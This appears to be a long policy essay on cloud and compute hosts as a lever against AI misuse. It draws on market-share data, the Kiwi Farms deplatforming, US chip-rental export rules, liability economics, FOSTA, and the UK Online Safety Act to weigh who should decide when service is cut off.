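How long a customer takes to move to another provider depends on what it has to transfer. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an archive of 10,000 terabytes takes about 93 days to copy, while a language model of 750 gigabytes takes ten minutes. A customer that has built its product around one cloud's tools may also spend weeks or months rewriting code.

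### How concentrated the supply is

Three companies still sell most of the world's cloud services. Synergy Research Group estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave 2% each.

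The top three providers' share held steady, but customers can now buy much more elsewhere. The market grew 55% in a year, so the other providers' quarterly sales rose from roughly $41 billion to $66 billion.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of their computing power, mostly from a few large companies.

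On those figures, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and owners outside the big five held nearly six million of them. Very few hosts could therefore supply a developer that wants 500,000 chips, and losing one would set that developer back. Many more hosts could supply the 6,000-chip training run described earlier, which would need only 0.03% of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

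New suppliers can also appear quickly. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked where six of the largest clouds offered AI chips in October 2023. They found H100s only in the United States and the Netherlands, and in Norway they found none of the five chip types they looked for. Within three years, ByteDance's subsidiary had access to 2,000 newer chips in Norway through Nscale, which was not one of the six. A large cloud that refused a customer in 2023 could not have counted on that customer lacking alternatives for long.

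### What happened to Kiwi Farms

The 2022 campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms shows what can happen when many infrastructure companies refuse the same customer, although it did not involve AI. In August, a forum member sent armed police to a Canadian trans activist's home with a false report of murder. She then started the campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the forum.

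For *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson drew on years of collecting the forum's public posts. They had all 10.1 million posts, by 59,200 users, from January 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of traffic to its six main web addresses, and posts from its largest rival, Lolcow Farm. They compared daily activity before and after 3 September 2022, when Cloudflare acted.

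| Date in 2022 | What the companies did | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare stopped protecting it from attacks | Activity fell by about 20%, and the forum carried on at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, stopped too | The Russian address went down and visitors tried others |
| 15 September | Another protection company, DiamWall, and the provider of one of its web addresses withdrew | Within days every address was dead, and the forum was silent for about a week |
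| 23 October | Zayo, one of about 15 carriers at the top level of the internet, blocked it | It had been back since 27 September, and now went silent for another week |
| 30 October | Several carriers were still blocking it intermittently | It returned by sending its traffic through other carriers |

Apart from a brief carrier block in December, the forum then stayed online for the rest of the year, hosted by a company its owner had founded. But its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Around 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members.

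The effect was considerable, and a general loss of interest in such forums probably doesn't explain it, because activity at Lolcow Farm did not change significantly. Attackers were also flooding Kiwi Farms with traffic during those months, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the companies. The study ends in December 2022, too early to show whether the users who left stayed away.

Posts are also an imperfect measure of harm. If a small core did most of the stalking, losing casual readers may have protected fewer people than the halving suggests. Some discussion moved to Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it reopened. The publicity briefly doubled the forum's traffic, and the newcomers grew more toxic during their first few weeks.

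The forum outlasted the campaign against it. The campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day in August, fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks, and almost none two weeks after that. When the forum looked for its next supplier, nobody was pressing that supplier to refuse. Vu and colleagues conclude that even a series of court orders against individual suppliers would probably achieve little unless the authorities could also stop the people who kept the site running.

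In 2021 DreamHost stopped registering the forum's web address but gave it 14 days to find another company, and the forum carried on without interruption. A notice period protects innocent customers from sudden disruption, but it also gives a determined abuser time to move to another provider.

A single host can cause a longer outage if the customer depends heavily on it. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, on 10 January 2021, and Parler did not relaunch until 15 February, five weeks later. That was more than twice as long as the two silent weeks at Kiwi Farms combined. Amazon's decision was not Parler's only problem, because Apple and Google had also removed its app from their stores.

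The difference between casual and core users probably applies to AI customers too. If a host told the triage assistant's integrator to put a nurse between the software and the patients, the integrator would have little reason to resist, because it never wanted to give bad advice and adding a nurse would almost certainly be easier than moving to another host. But a security service that wants to record a whole population's phone calls will put up with a lot of trouble to continue.

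### Chinese developers and rented chips

A newer test came when a government made hosts in many countries restrict Chinese AI companies at the same time. Before November 2026, a single host's refusal would often have achieved little. Chinese companies dominated the market for rented chips in Southeast Asia (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*), so many hosts wanted their business.

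The American export rule has required a licence since 19 November for large rentals to Chinese-owned companies, wherever the data centre is. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, could not avoid the rule by renting in another continent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes Moonshot's interest in renting Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly to run finished models, though the company also asked about clusters for training.

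Chinese companies anticipated the restrictions and were trying to rent more capacity abroad a week before the rule took effect, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). This could gain them little if their hosts had to obtain licences by February to keep serving them.

There are early signs that the rule is having an effect:

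- **Cancelled rentals.** Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026), which adds that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model.
- **Suspended shipments.** Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily halting deliveries, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports.
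- **Falling rents.** Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, describes Asian data centres trying to sell their capacity to American customers instead. The hourly price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7% in under four weeks, from $7.72 to $7.19.

Rents can fall for many reasons, but if Chinese customers had only moved from one Asian host to another, the hosts would have had less need to look for American customers.

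Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

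These predictions date from the first days of the rule. Moonshot's prediction depends on a complete loss of access. But BIS may grant some licences, and some customers may stay under the threshold or hide their use by going through another company. The New York Times has reported, for example, that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

It is also hard to separate the effect of losing chips from that of other obstacles. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for releasing its GLM-5.5 model. The Business Times attributes part of the delay to better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could now push the release into 2027.

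Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, partly makes up for missing chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output for this purpose. A compute host and a seller of model access can therefore each weaken the other's restrictions. If the host refuses to rent chips to a developer but the seller lets that developer collect millions of answers, the host's refusal causes less delay.

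Developers can adapt in other ways. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of the planned GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match ones with two to three trillion parameters. Alibaba is using more of its own chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or anything they rented abroad. On Epoch AI's figures, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, and the 6,000-chip training run would take less than 1% of them.

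The American rule therefore looks much more likely to delay Chinese developers than to stop them. The delay is still worthwhile if others use it to repair vulnerable software, as Microsoft urges. Hospitals that do nothing during a six-month delay will face much the same attacks when it ends.

### Running a model that anyone can download

The strongest objection to relying on hosts is that some models are open-weight. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a customer can run the model without the developer and needs a host only for a modest amount of hardware.

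An open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, the same size as the model underneath GLM-5.4, fills 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A server with eight B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast memory, so one server can run it, for about $1,400 a day at November's price. If the host closes the account, the customer can copy the model to another host the same day or buy a server. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer without a host.

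By contrast, a customer who pays for access to a closed model has nothing to copy. If the seller refuses service and no other company sells the model, the customer must settle for a different one. Vu and colleagues point out a similar difference between websites. A social network can permanently delete a group's posts because it holds the only working copy, whereas the administrators of an independent forum can back everything up and restore it elsewhere.

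Ansari cites one researcher who argues that capable open-weight models make control through computing power partly obsolete, and another who argues that restricting access to such models without governing the hardware only moves the risk. That seems right for a gang writing fraudulent letters, since one host's refusal would delay it by only an afternoon.

The objection is weaker for very large-scale abuses. Suppose a security service wants to transcribe a million phone calls an hour, each lasting three minutes. About 50,000 calls are in progress at any moment. If one chip can handle 100 of them, the service needs 500 chips running day and night, and storage for the recordings. It can download the model for free, but losing its host would still disrupt the transcription. A rich state could then build its own data centre, but that would take longer than downloading a model.

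Heavy computing during use may also become more common. In Ansari's illustration, a developer uses a hundredth of the training computation and makes up the difference with extra computing each time someone uses the model. Such a model would be cheaper to train secretly but more expensive to run, so a host would lose some leverage over the developer and gain some over the model's heaviest users.

Hosts have the most power over an open-weight model before it is trained. A host that refuses a dangerous training run may delay the model by months for everyone who would have downloaded it. After publication, the host can remove its own customers' copies, but not those on other people's computers.

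## Whether duties produce care or needless refusals, and who should decide

A host that must pay when a customer causes harm can check its customers more carefully or refuse everyone who looks risky. Legislators usually want careful checks, but refusing is often cheaper.

### When refusal pays

Suppose a small company sells an AI triage assistant to clinics and rents its machines from a cloud host. The host makes $50,000 a year in profit from the account. If the assistant causes a disaster, the host will owe $10 million. Serving the company is worthwhile for the host only while

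chance of disaster × $10 million < $50,000

The two sides are equal at a chance of 0.5%, or one in 200. If the chance is higher, the host does better to refuse and lose only the $50,000. Other rules change this threshold.

| Rule | Refusal pays above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 0.5% | $50,000 is 0.5% of $10 million |
| Liability capped at $1 million | 5% | $50,000 is 5% of $1 million |
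| A safe harbour that costs $20,000 a year to qualify for and protects the host nine times in ten | 3% | Profit falls to $30,000, and the average bill for a disaster to $1 million |
| Full liability, plus a duty to serve with a $500,000 penalty for refusing a harmless customer | About 5.2% | Refusing now carries a risk too |
| Complete immunity | Never | A disaster costs the host nothing |

None of these points is necessarily the right one. Suppose the assistant is worth $1 million a year to everyone who benefits from it, mostly patients, and a disaster would do $10 million of damage. The assistant is then worth running if the annual risk of disaster is below 10%. A fully liable host would stop serving the company at a risk of 0.5%, because it bears the whole loss but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. An immune host would continue even if a disaster were more likely than not.

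Reviewing a customer can be better than serving or refusing it outright. Suppose the host puts the risk at 2%, and a $20,000 review would catch nine in ten dangerous customers. The host expects to lose $150,000 if it serves the company without a review but to make about $9,000 if it reviews the company first, so it will pay for the review. But if the account brought in only $10,000, the review would cost more than that, and the host would refuse the company without one.

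The same penalty can make a host too strict with a clinic's supplier and too lenient with a very large customer. A host that makes $6 million from one customer would keep that customer at any risk below 60%, even with full liability. Nscale's dependence on one ByteDance subsidiary gave it a similar reason to be lenient.

### Evidence from copyright complaints

American copyright law protects online services that remove material after a complaint, so a service has a reason to comply even when it doubts the complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is a study of how well this works. For the quantitative part, researchers closely examined about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

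News reports on the result said that almost 30% of takedown requests were "problematic". At that rate, about 32 million of all 108 million requests would be problematic. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices had mostly gone to Google, so the figure does not describe takedown requests in general. The figure also does not measure wrongful removals, because a problematic request may be doubtful without being false, and Google could reject it.

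Even so, these should have been fairly easy cases. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* explains that large entertainment companies sent many of the requests to Google's web search, usually about obvious, large-scale copying. A complaint that a triage assistant underrates jaw pain is much harder to judge than a complaint about a pirated film.

A compute host would receive far fewer complaints than Google, so it could have a person read each one. Its mistakes would also do more damage, because several hospitals may lose a service at once if it wrongly closes an integrator's account, whereas people may still find a page that Google wrongly removes from its search results.

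### Evidence from the 2018 sex-trafficking law

FOSTA, a US law enacted in April 2018, narrowed online services' immunity under Section 230 in cases involving sex trafficking. It also made it a crime to run an online platform with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years in prison for operators who promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregard that they are contributing to sex trafficking.

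In *Sex Trafficking* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how prosecutors and victims had used the new provision. It searched court records, asked every federal prosecutor's office for cases and looked at 27 platforms. It found at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled such platforms, but only one under the heavier part of the new provision. Prosecutors said this was because the law was new and older laws had worked well. One person had sued for damages under the provision, and a court dismissed the case in March 2021.

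The market changed substantially, even though there were few prosecutions. Many operators moved their platforms abroad, and buyers and sellers scattered across other sites, which made it harder for police to collect tips and evidence. However, federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site, five days before the act became law. GAO attributes the changes to both events together, so its review does not isolate the act's effect.

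Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* calls the act a cautionary tale and cites studies suggesting that it probably put sex workers in more danger, because some lost the websites where they advertised and had to work on the street. But the GAO official responsible for the review told Filter, for *Federal Watchdog*, that it might be premature to say the law was of little use after only three years.

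The most relevant lesson for computing is that a host loses evidence when it drops a suspicious customer. It can no longer measure the customer's computing use or answer a court's request for its records. A large AI developer would find it harder to move abroad than the advertising sites did, but a gang that needs one server could move as easily as those sites did.

### Banks that drop whole groups

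Some banks have closed the accounts of entire groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, because money-laundering rules made them risky or expensive to check. Bankers call this "de-risking". A bank that earns $3,000 a year from a small money-transfer shop, but would have to spend $10,000 a year checking it, loses money on the account even if the shop is honest.

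The comparison fits frontier computing badly. A customer that rents $100 million of chips can easily pay the cost of being investigated, so a host has little reason to drop all such customers. It fits smaller customers better. If a law made hosts check every medical AI company, a host might stop accepting those with fewer than 50 employees. Hosts might also turn away foreign universities and security researchers, because their work can look suspicious and they bring in little money.

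A high threshold for the duty would avoid most of this. If a rule must cover small customers, a government could let them use one certificate with every host, so the clinic's supplier would go through one review instead of five.

### Four ways to decide

**The host** can act within minutes and has the technical controls. But it may know little about medicine or war, and its judgment depends on how valuable the customer is to it. It is best suited to decide in emergencies and in cases that depend on facts it can verify, such as a stolen credit card or a false company address.

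A regulator can decide whether a host may serve a customer before service begins, by granting or refusing a licence. The American export rule works this way for large rentals to Chinese-owned companies. A host with a licence doesn't have to guess whether a court will later call the customer dangerous. However, officials also have an incentive to refuse too often, because people will blame them for approving a customer that causes a disaster but will rarely hear about a clinic that never got its computers.

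Officials acting in a hurry can also issue orders that are too broad. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, three days after Anthropic had released one of them to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass. A cloud host that received a similar order might also have to cut off people the order did not cover.

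A court can hear from the customer, the host and the people who depend on the service. But it is slower, and the judge needs good evidence about what switching the service off will do.

A **trusted notifier** is an expert body whose complaints a host must take seriously, such as a health inspectorate for medical AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must similarly give priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers". A notifier can supply the medical knowledge that a host lacks. But a nervous host may treat each notice as an order, so that the notifier in effect decides the case without the other side being heard.

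### Britain's court orders

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* has the most developed procedure for making other companies withdraw support from an offending online service. The act covers services such as social networks and search engines, so it probably wouldn't cover the triage assistant, but a similar procedure could still be used for AI.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court for a "service restriction order" against companies that directly or indirectly help the service operate. The act lists payment firms, search engines and advertising networks as examples. It does not list cloud hosts, but the definition looks wide enough to include them. While the act was still a bill, Open Rights Group's *Access denied* named AWS and Cloudflare as possible targets.

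Ofcom must normally show that the offending service has broken, and is still breaking, an enforceable requirement. It must also show a further reason to involve other companies, for example that the provider ignored Ofcom's formal decision or that the danger is too urgent to wait for one. The judge can make the order only if it is an appropriate and proportionate way to prevent harm to people in the UK, and must consider the rights of the offending provider, the supplier and British users.

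The order has to name the supplier, set out what it must do and by when, and include an end date. It can require the supplier to end a contract, but as far as possible it must affect only how the service operates for British users.

Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom apply for an "access restriction order" if withdrawing support would not prevent significant harm. The order can make internet providers block the service. The court can also make interim orders while a case continues, and under section 147 these can require an internet provider to tell people who try to reach the service, where possible, that a court has restricted it.

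### The suicide forum

Ofcom came close to using these powers in 2026, against a forum that campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. According to Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), in May it fined the forum's American provider £950,000 for failing to protect British users from illegal content that encouraged suicide, and warned that it was preparing to ask a court to block the forum.

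The forum already tried to block visitors from Britain, but registered users there could still log in. After the fine, it closed this gap for nearly all of them, though people using a VPN, which can hide a user's location, could still get in. Ofcom found no further change that would keep out British users without affecting people elsewhere, so the forum was no longer breaking the act and Ofcom no longer had grounds for a court order. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum reopened to British users, but the act has no procedure for this.

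The threat of a court order achieved much of what an order would have, since people can use VPNs to get around internet providers' blocks as well as the forum's own. No supplier had to drop anyone. But the forum could remove its block at any time, and Ofcom would then have to go to court.

Fines give Ofcom little leverage over such services. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a parliamentary committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that total. Most of the providers Ofcom had pursued were small and based abroad. This explains why a regulator might turn to the companies that serve them.

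Griffiths suggests several changes. Courts could make orders after a breach has stopped, or because a provider has not paid a fine. An order could cover copies of a banned site without a new hearing. In urgent cases, Ofcom could get an interim order if it had grounds to suspect a breach, without having to show that one was likely. Parliament could also let Ofcom itself order a provider to take temporary action.

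Extending an order to copies is a modest change, because a court has already judged the original. Acting on suspicion is riskier. If a similar rule covered AI, a hospital could lose its triage assistant before anyone had shown it was faulty. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), the lawyer Graham Smith explains that a law with such wide powers needs safeguards on how the regulator uses them, and that these safeguards inevitably take time. Parliament cannot remove many of the delays without removing some of the protection.

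A court order can also lead to a needlessly broad refusal. Quad9 runs a free service that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. *DNS provider Quad9 declines French court order to block sites* (Jackson, 2026) reports that a French court ordered Quad9 to block certain sites in November 2026, and Quad9 cut off all of France instead. A free service earns nothing directly from French users, so even a small expense or risk can make leaving the country attractive. Courts should therefore consider what an order will cost the intermediary, and perhaps make the party that wants the block pay for it.

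### When someone outside the company raises the alarm

Perez argues that AI law gives outsiders nothing like the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone can press. In almost all of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies he surveyed, a decision to stop a system depends on information from the company that the rules are supposed to control.

Outsiders have some rights. Under the EU AI Act, a person can complain to a national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A hospital that finds a danger in a high-risk system must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authority, but the hospital has no say in whether others keep using the system. Airlines and railways also rely on manufacturers' knowledge, but they have their own engineers, and independent investigators can examine accidents.

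California's 30-day rule for deepfake pornography is a partial exception, because a victim's notice starts a legal deadline for the host. It seems to fall outside Perez's survey, which leaves out laws that ban a particular kind of output.

Only seven of the 40 instruments contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. None of those in force is addressed to the companies that run the underlying servers, chips or power supply. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nothing had stopped the system in 972 of them. In 506 of those, the means to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use. In another 126, someone would have had to build the technology to stop the system first.

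These numbers support giving someone clearer authority, but they depend on how Perez classified the cases. He counted cases involving deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although reliable screening for them may not be technically possible. The pattern was reversed for AI agents, since the technology to stop them was usually missing. The incidents come from a database of things that went wrong, so they include few cases in which someone prevented the harm.

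Perez would let a public agency order compute hosts and other infrastructure companies to interrupt specified agent activity when serious harm is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give such orders only to the companies that operate the AI, not to their hosts. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

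An outsider's warning could set a deadline for the regulator to respond. It should not stop a system automatically, because a competitor could then switch off the triage assistant with an email. If a doctor sent the regulator three recorded cases of bad advice, for example, the regulator might have two working days to act or explain why it would not.

### Safeguards for each route

Whoever decides, the customer should learn what it is accused of and have someone else review the decision. The other safeguards depend on the mistakes each decision-maker is likely to make.

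| Who decides | Likely mistake | Most useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Drops small customers and keeps large ones | Written reasons, a chance to reply, and an appeal to someone outside the sales team |
| Regulator | Takes too long, or bans too much | Published criteria, a deadline for decisions, and quick review by a court |
| Court | Acts too late, or misjudges the side effects | Emergency hearings, technical evidence from the host, and an end date |
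| Trusted notifier | Sends weak complaints that hosts treat as orders | Independence from competitors, published error rates, and loss of its status after repeated mistakes |

Patients and others who depend on a service also need protection when it is shut down. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would require each emergency order to limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless the agency showed that the order was still necessary, and specify who could certify that service may resume.

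Suppose a health inspectorate tells a host on a Friday morning that the triage assistant has missed three heart attacks. The host passes the evidence to the integrator and the hospitals at once. By noon the integrator must either put a nurse between the assistant and the patients or switch off its advice. If it does neither, the host suspends the assistant for up to seven days, and a judge hears the case within that time.

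The suspension should not affect medical records or appointments, which is possible only if the integrator has kept them in accounts separate from the assistant's. Patients who open the assistant should see a message with the emergency number and a line to a nurse. Before the assistant returns, the inspectorate should check that it now recognises the symptoms it missed.

When a gang uses a rented server to clone voices, the host should suspend the account before giving its reasons, because a warning would give the gang time to copy its software to another host. The customer can still appeal, and a quick appeal would limit the damage if the host has made a mistake and the customer is really an audiobook company.
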